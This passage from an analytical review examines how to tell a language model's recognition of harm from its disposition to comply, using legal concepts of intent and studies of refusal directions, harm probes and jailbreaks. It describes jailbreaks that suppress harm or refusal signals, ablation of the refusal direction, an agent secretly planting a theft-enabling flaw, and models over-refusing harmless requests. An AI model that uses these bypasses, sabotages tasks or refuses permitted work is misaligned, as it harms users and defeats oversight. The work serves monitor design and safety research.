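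That would still be weak evidence, because developers train assistants to anticipate what users need. An assistant helping with a birthday cake may also suggest a substitute without being asked when it learns that a guest is allergic to nuts. Researchers would need to compare the harmful task with a matched harmless one. If the model adapts equally in both, general helpfulness is the likely explanation, even when the model is helping a poisoner.

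A more informative test is to have the user abandon the plan. An assistant that was only serving the user would then have no reason to continue. A model with its own aim of causing the death would have a reason to revive the plan, or to give advice that makes the death more likely without the user noticing. Researchers would also want to find an internal state that predicts this behaviour, and show that removing it stops the behaviour without affecting ordinary help. If removing it made the model refuse everything, they would probably have once again found the disposition to comply.

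### The user's intent is a separate matter

In a criminal trial, an accomplice's state of mind includes what they knew about the principal's intent, such as whether a supplier knew what a customer planned to do. A monitor that reads activations has access to the model's states but not the user's, so the text is its only source of information about the user.

A monitor that reads a model's activations can't distinguish between users who send identical input, even if their intentions differ. Suppose 1,000 people send an identically worded question about poisonous plants, with nothing before it, and ten of them plan to poison someone. The model computes the same activations for each request, so a probe must give all 1,000 the same score. If the monitor flags them, it blocks 990 people who have no such plan, and if it doesn't, all ten poisoners get through. A better probe would not help, because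 the activations contain nothing that separates the ten from the rest.

Users can also reword a request without changing their plans. If someone planning a poisoning claims to be writing a detective novel, the harm signal may fall even though the danger has not. A high score is therefore evidence about the request, and only indirectly about the person who sent it.

### The objection that models intend nothing

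Some legal scholars would reject any comparison with mental states. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that AI "doesn't 'intend' anything". They say that people anthropomorphise AI when they describe it as lying or hallucinating, and that looking for its state of mind is largely fruitless because it is not sentient and has none.

Henderson and colleagues are mainly concerned with who is liable for harmful speech. US law usually makes liability for speech depend on what the speaker knew or intended. If the model has no state of mind, courts must look to the company, which will rarely have the required knowledge or intent either. Henderson and colleagues discuss Rice v. Paladin (1997), a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which a reader had used to murder three people. The publisher was unusually exposed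 because it had conceded that it intended to assist criminals. A company whose chatbot wrote a similar manual on request would be unlikely to admit such an intent, which could leave nobody liable.

#### Defining intent by what a system does

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, assumes the opposite, that intent does not require a human brain. New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to reach food, and bee colonies compare nest sites before moving. Companies can also commit crimes that require intent, although Ashton acknowledges that a critic could answer that companies are made up of people who have intentions.

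Ashton uses criminal law to write definitions that could apply to any system that chooses actions and predicts their effects. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted differently.
- It is able to observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, the action could foreseeably cause the result.
- It aims at the result, or some other action was foreseeably less likely to cause it.

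The second half of the last condition, which Ashton calls *implicit aim*, is too loose to separate purpose from knowledge. A chatbot can nearly always refuse, and refusing the poisoner is less likely to cause a death than answering. Under this condition, any chatbot that could foresee the death and answered anyway would count as directly intending it, as would the clerk who sells to everyone.

Ashton defends the condition as a description of what courts already do. Courts can't observe a defendant's thoughts, so they infer the aim from the choice. Someone who fires a gun at a person's head can hardly deny meaning to hurt them. But Ashton also argues that algorithms are different because people can inspect them. If so, there is less need to infer an aim from the existence of a safer option.

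A separate definition covers side effects, which an agent *obliquely* intends if it is almost certain that they will follow from its action or from the result it directly intends. Ashton adapts a standard legal example in which someone plants an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. Suppose the bomb has a 10% chance of exploding. The probability of the passengers' deaths is then

P(deaths | bomb planted) = 0.1

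P(deaths | explosion) = 1

The deaths are unlikely overall but certain if the plan works, so the bomber obliquely intends them. This is roughly what the Model Penal Code calls knowledge. But under the looser implicit-aim condition, the bomber also directly intends the deaths, because leaving the bomb at home would have made them less likely. That condition therefore removes the distinction between direct and oblique intent that the second definition is supposed to draw.

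The definition of oblique intent is more useful for chatbots. If a chatbot's reply is directed only at giving the user a good answer, a death is not almost certain to follow, even when the request is plainly harmful. This is another reason to compare recognition with knowledge of a fact rather than knowledge of a result.

#### A test based on what would change

Ashton also describes an earlier approach, by Max Kleiman-Weiner, Joseph Halpern and colleagues, that gives a clearer meaning to "aim". Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if its best plan would change if that outcome were impossible. The bomber would still have planted the bomb if the plane had been empty, so the bomber did not intend the deaths. The bomber did intend the explosion, because a bomb that could not explode would bring no insurance money.

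Ashton criticises this approach because it never treats side effects as intended, whereas the law sometimes does. For a monitor, that is an advantage, because it separates what a model aims to do from what it knows will happen. The approach also counts harmful means as intended, which seems right. Ashton cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he intended to corrupt an official, even though that was not his ultimate goal. Similarly, an AI agent might disable a security check to finish a harmless task. If it tries a second way of disabling the check when the first fails, the aim of disabling it is guiding the agent's actions, even if the agent would have left the check alone had it not been in the way.

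Applying the test to a safety-trained model requires care. If researchers change the poisoner's request so that nobody could be hurt, the model may become more willing to help because it no longer has a reason to refuse. That change is expected of a model that avoids harm. It would be evidence that the model aims at harm if it stopped helping, or shifted to another target, when the harm became impossible.

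#### Tracing intent back to people

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) accept that an AI system cannot have a guilty mind, and they oppose making it a legal person. They propose that courts use three observable features of the system as evidence about the people behind it. They treat its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the care its makers took.

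If a developer rewarded a system during training for getting around copyright protections, Mukherjee and Chang would treat that as direct evidence that the developer specifically intended to infringe. A reward for keeping users engaged no matter what, which foreseeably led to harmful content, might be evidence only of recklessness or negligence.

This answers a different question from Ashton's. Reward functions and training data are evidence of what developers asked for, but a trained model may not behave that way. A developer could reward only harmless answers and still end up with a model that gives harmful ones. Operational agency may help a court assign blame among people, but a monitor could not use it to determine whether the model itself has an aim.

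#### What remains if the objection is right

Even if Henderson and colleagues are right that language models have no states of mind, the concepts of recognition of harm and a disposition to comply still apply to models, because the definitions refer only to what a signal varies with and what happens when someone changes it. A developer could use either signal without deciding whether models have minds.

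A system that has no experiences can still have an aim in a limited sense, because an outcome can guide it as a set temperature guides a thermostat. The Code's definition of purpose would have to drop the word "conscious" to cover such an aim.

If a model has no mind, it can't be blamed, calling it a knowing accomplice is only an analogy, and its supposed ill will is no reason to treat it more harshly. There is still a practical reason to worry more about an aim than about mere compliance. Whether or not it has a mind, a system that works around obstacles is harder to stop than one that only answers questions.

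### Telling knowledge from recklessness in the human brain

Even in people, who do have states of mind, the legal categories are hard to distinguish by measuring brain activity. Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, tried to do so with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which estimates where the brain is most active from changes in blood oxygen.

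The researchers scanned 40 people playing a smuggling game. On each turn, a participant saw one to five suitcases, exactly one of which held valuable contents, and ten tunnels, up to eight of them guarded. The participant then decided whether to carry a randomly chosen suitcase through a randomly chosen tunnel. Participants knew they would be carrying the contents when they saw only one suitcase, but when they saw five, they knew only that there was a 20% chance. The researchers treated turns with one suitcase as knowing and turns with more than one as reckless.

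*Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (Jones, Montague and Yaffe, 2020), an essay for lawyers by three members of the team, describes the stakes. Participants earned $2,000 in pretend money if they got the contents through and lost $4,000 if they were caught with them. They took home 1% of their balance from one randomly chosen turn.

The researchers trained a classifier on scans from the moment the suitcases appeared, using only turns on which the participant then carried one. Since the choice was the same on all these turns, the classifier could not succeed just by detecting it. The equivalent for a language model would be to test a harm probe only on requests that the model answers.

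Half of the participants learned the risk of a search before they saw the suitcases and half learned it afterwards, and the order made a large difference.

| Comparison with one suitcase | Search risk shown first | Suitcases shown first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two suitcases (50% risk) | 55.3% correct, AUROC 0.678 | 32.2% correct, AUROC 0.259 |
| Three suitcases (33% risk) | 79.6% correct, AUROC 0.924 | 35.3% correct, AUROC 0.38 |
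| Four suitcases (25% risk) | 75.7% correct, AUROC 0.82 | 34.2% correct, AUROC 0.349 |
| Five suitcases (20% risk) | 71% correct, AUROC 0.789 | 32.1% correct, AUROC 0.287 |

In the first group, the classifier could distinguish knowledge from a risk of 33% or less, but not reliably from a risk of 50%. In the second group, it failed at every level of risk. Vilares and colleagues treat the scores far below one half as a failure to distinguish the two states, although scores that low might suggest that the classifier reversed them.

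Both groups saw the same pictures of suitcases, so the number of objects on the screen can't by itself explain the classifier's success with the first group. One explanation the researchers offer is that participants worked out the risks only once they had all the information. The first group could do this as soon as the suitcases appeared, while the second still had to wait for the tunnels. If so, the classifier may have depended on brain activity involved in weighing a decision, and not on knowledge alone. Probes that read a language model's template tokens face a similar problem. The researchers did check one alternative by removing effects linked to the chance of being caught, and their results held.

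The researchers are cautious about their findings. Their sample was small and came from one part of Virginia, nobody risked prison, and participants were given exact probabilities, which people rarely have in real life. The same brain patterns might also appear in situations that have nothing to do with crime. The researchers assigned the classifier's labels by common sense, assuming that a person who sees only one suitcase knows what is in it. The classifier could identify a mental state only while the person was in the scanner, so it can't show what a defendant was thinking months earlier.

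Jones and colleagues compare the classifier's 71% with earlier experiments in which ordinary people, asked to sort knowing from reckless behaviour, did little better than chance. This comparison makes the classifier look better than it should, because those people judged written stories about crimes, while the classifier sorted scans from a single game in which the researchers controlled the odds.

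The study also did not test purpose. Everyone in the game had the same financial reason to carry the contents, and the researchers leave the difference between knowing and purposeful states to future work. The study is therefore a precedent for reading degrees of certainty from a physical system, but not for detecting purpose.

### Why a monitor can act on weaker evidence

A criminal court needs strong proof of a specific mental state because it judges a particular person after the event and may send that person to prison. A monitor acts before the harm, and a mistake usually means that someone doesn't get an answer.

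Judge Learned Hand, who overturned Peoni's conviction, also gave negligence law a formula that suits this situation. Mukherjee and Chang use it in their account of safety design. A person should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that blocking a request costs 1 unit and the harm it might lead to would cost 1,000. If there is a 1 in 500 chance of harm, the expected loss is 2 units, so blocking is worthwhile. That probability is nowhere near the practical certainty that the law requires for knowledge.

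Scale strengthens the case for acting early. Ashton points out that an automated system can turn a tiny risk into a near-certainty by repeating it. If one reply in 10,000 led to serious harm, a shop clerk might work for a lifetime without meeting a case, but a service that sent 100,000 such replies should expect about ten.

The argument gets weaker as the consequences for the user get worse. Sending a request to a second, more careful monitor has little effect on the user. Closing someone's account or reporting them to the police is much closer to what a court does, because it blames a particular person. The developer needs evidence of what the user intended before doing either, and the model's activations can provide only the evidence of intent that comes from the text.

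A monitor's output may also be used in court. Mukherjee and Chang would allow logged risk scores as evidence that a developer could have foreseen a harm. Henderson and colleagues worry that a company that keeps correcting its model may create evidence that it knew about the problem, which gives it a reason not to look for problems. A developer that records thousands of flags and ignores them could be in a worse legal position than one that never installed a monitor. This is a reason to act on the flags, but it might also discourage a company from collecting them.

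### Which signal each monitoring job seems to need

Developers use monitors for several jobs, and the definitions alone suggest that no single signal will suit all of them.

| Job | What the monitor must find | Signal it seems to need | Nearest legal state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking a request | Harmful requests, before the model replies | Recognition of harm in the request | Knowledge of what the help is for |
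| Stopping a response | Harmful content in a reply as the model writes it | Recognition of harm in the reply so far | Knowledge of what one is supplying |
| Finding training failures | Harmful requests that the model answers, and harmless ones that it refuses | Recognition of harm and disposition to comply, compared with each other | Knowing help, or innocent help; none for over-refusal |
| Detecting a model that pursues harm | Behaviour that adapts so that harm succeeds | Aim | Purpose |

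A monitor that blocks requests cannot rely only on the model's disposition to comply, because it would miss a poisoner whose request the model is ready to answer.

Deciding when to stop a response requires monitoring the response itself, because a reading taken at the end of the request would miss two cases. A user can ask an innocent-looking question and receive a dangerous answer, or a model can begin with a refusal and then provide the information anyway.

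Training failures are the clearest case for using both signals. If a model answers the poisoner without registering any harm, its developers need to teach it to recognise such requests. If it registers the harm and answers anyway, more examples of harmful requests may not help, because the problem is how the model responds to harm it has registered. Developers can look for a disposition to help poisoners before release because, as Ashton notes, an algorithm deployed without further learning is, in a sense, already committed to what it will do in each situation.

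The last job, detecting a harmful aim, is the hardest because the other two signals might not reveal it. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to tidy up some accounting software, and the agent secretly adds a flaw that will let someone steal from the company. A monitor that reads only the request and the agent's willingness to comply would find nothing unusual, because the request is harmless and the agent is willing to do it. The agent's recognition of harm might still register as it writes the code. But that signal could look the same if the agent had noticed a flaw while copying someone else's code, so the monitor would need to detect the agent's aim to tell sabotage from carelessness.

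## Behavioural tests: what can be inferred from a model's answers

Researchers outside the companies that build the leading models usually can't read those models' activations, so they have to work from the answers. Answers can show that a model is able to identify a request as harmful and helps with it anyway, but they are much weaker evidence of why it helps.

### Asking about a request, then making it

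The basic design uses each request in two separate conversations. In the first, the researcher asks the model whether the request is harmful. In the second, the researcher simply makes the request. If the model calls the question about the uncle's tea harmful in the first conversation but names a plant in the second, the researcher counts one case of flagging a request but still helping with it.

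Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SDGO*, ran this comparison on seven models with 500 jailbreaks, which they made by disguising requests from a public collection of harmful prompts. Almost all the models flagged many more jailbreaks than they resisted. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, flagged all 500 but replied safely to only 21%. A similar comparison in *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) found a gap of about 80% for the same model and nearly 60% for Llama-3.1-70B.

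A model can also fail to flag a jailbreak and still reply safely. In a further test by Ding and colleagues, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did this in 15% of cases, while in another 21% it flagged the jailbreak and still produced harmful content. The model may not have understood the disguised request in some of the cases where it replied safely without flagging it.

All 500 requests were harmful, so a model that called every request harmful would have matched Qwen's perfect score. The score therefore doesn't show that Qwen can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

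In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) tested five open models on 20 scenarios in each of seven areas of wrongdoing, which gave 100 model-scenario pairs per area. Each scenario had two versions, one asking the model to analyse the harm and one asking it to help. A judge model graded the replies from 1 to 5. Bugaud counted a pair as a mismatch if the model scored at least 4 for identifying the harm and at least 3 for harmful guidance. The mismatch rate was 4% for human trafficking, 14% for election manipulation, 53% for scientific fraud and 79% for surveillance.

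These figures probably overstate how often models notice harm and ignore it. The analytical version told the model to identify the harm and recommend protections, which revealed that there was harm to find. Surveillance is also a doubtful case, since monitoring employees is often legal. A model that lists the civil-liberties objections but still designs the system may be treating the work as objectionable but allowed, as many consultants would. Bugaud notes that the models helped least in the areas with dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies, although seven areas are too few to show why.

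Bugaud also tried the scenarios on five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, through GitHub's Copilot tool. These models helped much less, and four of the five never helped with trafficking, corruption, election manipulation or environmental crime. The results apply to the models as accessed through Copilot, which may add its own filters.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes harmless requests and avoids the leading question. It tests agents that operate a computer, on tasks where the user means no harm. In one task, the agent has to book a spa session for a client. One page shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, while another shows that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub. In the harmless version of the task, the water is at 32 °C.

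The researchers showed models the pages and asked whether to proceed or stop. Models that reasoned in writing first answered "stop" for 90–97% of the harmful tasks and only 9–15% of their harmless twins, so they could tell the two apart. Yet when the same models acted as agents, they completed 18–51% of the harmful tasks, and they had answered "stop" to 81–89% of the ones they completed.

Without written reasoning, models answered "stop" for 62–73% of the harmful tasks but also for 38–44% of their harmless counterparts. Much of their failure may therefore have come from not recognizing the danger.

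### What harmless requests add to a refusal rate

A high refusal rate on harmful requests could come from a model that detects harm or from one that refuses everything, so it has the same weakness as Qwen's perfect score.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this with encoded prompts, a common kind of jailbreak. They replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same, and added a sentence telling the model that the request was encoded. They sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, each once in plain text and once encoded. The table shows the share that each model refused.

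| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

When requests were encoded, Llama refused harmful ones more often than the other three models did, but it refused exactly as many harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would therefore rank it as the safest of the four. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two refusal rates the *harm gap*. Encoding reduced it from 82 percentage points to zero for Llama and from 81 to 61 for Qwen. Mistral's large apparent gain in safety came mostly from refusing all requests more often.

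The models could read the encoded text, and they could read the harmless requests about as well as the harmful ones, so comprehension does not explain the results. The sentence announcing the code explains some of them. When that sentence was added to unencoded text, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests and Qwen refused 12%, so the announcement alone explains most of the results for Llama.

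Llama refuses 99% of encoded requests, whether harmful or harmless, so its harm gap is zero. The model may no longer recognise which encoded requests are harmful, or it may still recognise them but refuse nearly everything for some other reason. Both explanations fit the same refusal rates, which is why Zhang and colleagues say that refusal rates can't distinguish lost recognition from unused recognition. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct, as it does when a model answers harmful requests.

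Zhang and colleagues tried to settle the question with a probe trained on activations from the plain requests. It separated the encoded versions almost perfectly, but they then realized that it might only be matching each encoded request to its plain version. When they tested it on requests left out of its training, its score fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, below the scores of probes on plain text, and they withdrew the original result. The lower scores suggest that some recognition was lost, but the researchers don't draw that conclusion from 100 requests of each kind.

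### Separating discrimination from readiness to refuse

A harm gap can shrink because a model gets worse at separating harmful from harmless requests, or because it becomes so ready to refuse that both rates approach 100%. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, distinguish these with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then

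d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that refusals separate the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily.

Qwen's figures in the table give a d′ of about 2.6 in plain text and 1.9 under encoding, while c falls from about −0.1 to −0.4. Encoding therefore made Qwen worse at separating the requests and more biased towards refusal.

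Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasized refusing than when it emphasized answering, but the changes in d′ were smaller and less consistent. More explicit instructions lowered the average c from 0.51 to 0.36 without reliably changing d′. If a developer tightens a system prompt and the model refuses more harmful requests, it may simply be refusing more requests of all kinds. The three most advanced models in the study responded to only 28–30 requests each, so the evidence comes mostly from open models.

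Even d′ doesn't measure recognition directly, as Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge. A model that recognised every harmful request but refused at random would have a d′ of zero.

An agent's harm rate can also be near zero because it fails to finish its tasks, not because it is careful. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort carried out 0.2% of the harmful tasks but completed only 42% of their harmless counterparts. GPT-6.1-sol at high effort had the same harm rate, largely because it ran out of steps in 93% of its attempts at the harmful tasks. At low effort it did better overall, completing 3.6% of the harmful tasks and 84% of the harmless ones. Some of the caution was real, since the commercial models named the risk when they stopped.

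### Looking for recognition in the reply

Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in the reply itself, without asking a separate question. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, used court judgments from China and the United States to write 5,747 requests for help with illegal acts, covering 269 types of offence. They called such help *complicit facilitation*, after the idea of complicity in criminal law. They measured how often each of ten models withheld help, gave a warning or responsible guidance, and correctly identified the legal violation.

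GPT-4o withheld help on about 57% of the requests in both countries. On the American requests, Llama-3.1-8B withheld help 85% of the time but identified the violation in only 3% of its replies. DeepSeek-R1 withheld help 53% of the time and identified the violation in 55% of its replies.

Despite its legal name, complicit facilitation requires neither knowledge nor purpose. It covers any help with an illegal request, so a model that mistook the request for an innocent one would still count as complicit. The separate rates for helping and for identifying violations also don't show how often a model identifies a violation and then helps with it. DeepSeek-R1 helped with 47% of the American requests and identified the violation in 55%, so it did both in somewhere between 2% and 47% of them.

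Labelling each reply for both features closes that gap. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, uses four labels:

| | Withholds help | Helps or answers only an innocent reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply shows recognition of the harm | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| Reply shows no recognition | Blind refusal | Deflection |

The label "blind refusal" can mislead. In the study by Wang and colleagues, most of Llama's refusals were brief statements that it could not help, which would count as blind even if the model had recognised the harm. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) is more careful. It separates harmful help that acknowledges the harm from harmful help that does not, and states that these labels describe only the answer, not whether the model internally recognised the harm.

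### When a model helps in part

All these tests need a rule for what counts as help. In Bugaud's scenarios, moving the cut-off on the five-point scale changed some results greatly. Models helped with 67% of the requests to exploit workers with a cut-off of 2, 50% with a cut-off of 3, and 6% with a cut-off of 4. For surveillance requests, the share fell only from 88% to 57%, so more of that help was detailed.

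In 2025, OpenAI made partial help with risky requests a goal of training. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the company had trained earlier models to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. When one of those models, o3, received two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, it fully answered the one in technical language and refused the blunter one.

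For GPT-5, OpenAI based the training on what the reply would make possible. The model could answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest alternatives. If the user clearly stated a harmful intent, it was still supposed to refuse. The reward for each reply was

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer is very helpful (h = 0.9) but plainly dangerous (s = 0). It earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, while a safe general answer with h = 0.6 earns 0.6.

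OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use. GPT-5's replies were safe more often, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Because the two models differed in many ways besides their safety training, Yuan and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in that training. The version trained to give safe completions was safer than the other when intent was unclear and about as safe when requests were malicious. Its safe replies to malicious requests were also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale.

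GPT-5's unsafe replies also tended to be less harmful than o3's. On prompts about dangerous biology, a grader rated 15% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's.

Labelling replies as either "comply" or "refuse" works badly when a model withholds dangerous help but offers something safe. Suppose a model declines to name a plant for the uncle's tea and offers to explain how wills work instead. The instructions to the judge model in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) count this as a refusal because the reply redirects the user to a safe alternative. Gupta and Tanwisuth would label it "safe help", which their calculation of d′ treats as a non-refusal. That calculation would group a model that recognizes the harm and withholds the dangerous part with one that names the plant.

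Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore also sort replies into six types, including safe help and requests for clarification. But finer labels are harder to apply. A human rater agreed with the automated labels on only 72 of 105 replies, and most disagreements involved safe help.

### Whether the model uses the judgment it states

Asking a model whether a request is harmful changes the input, and may produce a judgment that the model would not otherwise have formed. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* compared the words that models gave most weight to when judging requests and when answering them. The models gave more weight to the harmful content of a disguised request when judging it.

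To test how much the setting matters, Zhou and colleagues interrupted agents on the last page before a booking went through and asked a DeepSeek model whether the action should go ahead. It objected to 29–45% of the harmful bookings when the crucial fact about the client was in the record on the screen, but to only 2–14% when the fact had appeared earlier in an email. Objections were much more common when the question was asked separately with all the relevant pages supplied, so those rates overstate what the agent was taking into account when it acted.

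Some agents stated the danger without being asked. A newer DeepSeek version noted the conflict in its written reasoning before making 81–87% of its harmful bookings. This is better evidence of recognition than an answer to a separate question, but written reasoning may not reflect what drives the action. Researchers can investigate whether it does by resampling the reasoning.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether stated judgments control actions. Three open models were given 60 scenarios in which a tool could take an action prohibited by the stated rules. One model in 16 scenarios, another in 35 and the third in all 60 judged that the action should be blocked but still assigned it a higher probability than the alternatives. These were preferences among listed actions, which the models did not carry out.

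The researchers then steered the models' activations in a direction that made the models more likely to answer "block". This changed the preferred action less than 4% as much as steering along a direction derived from the actions themselves. However, putting the word "block" in the prompt strongly changed which action the models preferred. Asking about harm in the same conversation as the request may therefore change the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

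## Experiments that change the signals inside the model

To test whether a model uses its internal representation of harm, researchers steer the model by adding a direction to its activations or removing one, and see how its replies change. Without steering, neither the model's answers nor a probe's scores can show this.

### One direction that controls refusal

Most of these experiments build on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. In each model, they compared activations for harmful and harmless instructions and found a single direction that controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

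Arditi and colleagues suggested that many harmful instructions produce the same feature inside the model, and that this feature puts the model into a "should refuse" mode. Their results support the idea that refusal passes through a bottleneck, but don't show whether the bottleneck carries recognition of harm or the refusal itself.

If the direction carries recognition of harm, removing it makes the request about the uncle's tea look like a gardening question, so the model names a plant. Adding it makes a request for a cake recipe look dangerous, so the model refuses. If the direction carries only refusal, the model gives the same replies for different reasons. With the direction removed, it still registers the poisoning but no longer declines. With the direction added, it refuses the cake recipe even though it registers nothing wrong. An experiment that measures only refusals therefore can't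 distinguish the two cases.

Researchers' terminology reflected this ambiguity. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) explain how to extract a "refusal direction" and in the next paragraph call it a "harmfulness direction". According to Zhao and colleagues, other researchers often assumed that the direction represented harm, and predicted whether a request was harmful by measuring how similar an activation was to that direction.

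### Other languages and more directions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusal direction works outside English in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They used Google Translate to put English prompts into 13 other languages. Before any steering, Llama-3.1-8B answered 2% of the harmful prompts in English, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. Removing a direction computed from English prompts made models much more likely to comply in every language. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect, and compliance rose to around 90% or more.

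The languages therefore seem to share a mechanism for refusal, so the models' low refusal rate in Yoruba needs another explanation. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that activations for harmful and harmless prompts were often harder to tell apart outside English, and they argue that this weakens the refusal signal. If they are right, many of the Yoruba failures happen because the model doesn't recognize the harm.

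That explanation is plausible, but poor separation can also result from compliance. The researchers computed their directions at the template tokens, where a harmful request that the model is going to answer may look like a harmless one even if the model registered the harm earlier.

Wollschläger and colleagues questioned whether there is only one refusal direction. They used an optimiser to search for directions instead of averaging activations, and found several that control refusal, as well as *cones* of up to five dimensions. Any mixture of a cone's basic directions also controls refusal, as long as none has a negative weight.

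They also found that two directions at right angles to each other may not be independent. Pushing along one can change the projection onto the other in a later layer, because the layers in between don't treat the two separately. So a large angle between the harm and refusal directions doesn't by itself show that harm and refusal are separate. Researchers have to change one and check what happens to the other.

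Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions are needed to control refusal in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction gave nearly as much control as several together. Three methods of computing directions produced different ones that worked comparably well, so no particular direction was required.

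The researchers then told the models to refuse everything, including harmless requests such as explaining how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Removing the safety-refusal direction had little effect on these refusals. Even five directions computed from examples of refusing and agreeing to harmless requests did not control them reliably. The safety-refusal direction is therefore specific to the refusals that safety training produces, so it could still represent harm.

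### Four kinds of request at two positions

Zhao and colleagues began with the observation that chat models refuse harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the instruction are missing. The model has processed the whole request by the end of the instruction, so some of the refusal must form after that point. They therefore compared the last token of the instruction with the last template token.

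The researchers used the four groups of requests described earlier, all plain and without jailbreaks. The table shows whether the two mismatched groups were closer to the refused harmful cluster or to the accepted harmless one.

| Group | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, but the model accepts | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
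| Harmless, but the model refuses | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Suppose a model is about to answer the question about the uncle. At "tea", the last word of the request, its activation would resemble those for harmful requests that the model refuses. A few template tokens later, it would resemble those for requests for cake recipes, because activations there are grouped by whether the model will answer or refuse rather than by whether the request is harmful, as they are at "tea".

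Zhao and colleagues also examined the other template tokens and the tokens just before them. In every model, the last token of the instruction was the only one at which both mismatched groups clustered with the requests that matched them in harmfulness.

To measure how strongly an activation belongs to one cluster or the other, the researchers used a score that can be written as

s = cos(h, c₁) − cos(h, c₀)

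where h is the activation, c₁ is the centre of the refused harmful cluster and c₀ is the centre of the accepted harmless cluster. If the cosines at "tea" were 0.7 and 0.4, the score would be 0.3, on the harmful side. If they were 0.3 and 0.6 at the last template token, the score would be −0.3, on the side of acceptance.

The researchers call the score at the instruction token the model's belief about harmfulness and the score at the template token its belief about refusal. "Belief" here means only which cluster is closer. The two scores often disagreed. On jailbreaks, the refusal score was generally negative, while the harm score stayed high for some types. This suggests that some jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

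Chua and colleagues found that this depends on the type of jailbreak. They measured projections onto both directions for three attacks that had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B:

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR, which rewords the request | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

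A harm monitor that read only the end of the request would probably catch the first attack and miss the other two, although the signal can return while the model is writing its response. PAIR is also evidence against treating the refusal direction as a complete measure of the disposition to comply, because the refusal signal was present in these prompts and the model still gave a harmful answer.

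*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examines jailbreaks spread over several messages. Directions computed at the instruction token separated harmful from harmless conversations more consistently than those computed at the template tokens. The instruction-token directions also had little in common with directions that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that harm and refusal are distinct.

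Clusters alone don't show what the template tokens represent. Zhao and colleagues point out that the model might register harm correctly at the end of the instruction, then misjudge it a few tokens later and accept the request as harmless. The activation at the template token would then fall among those of accepted harmless requests, as it did in the experiment, even though the clusters there still reflected the model's judgment of harm. To rule this out, the researchers had to steer the model.

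### The reply-inversion test

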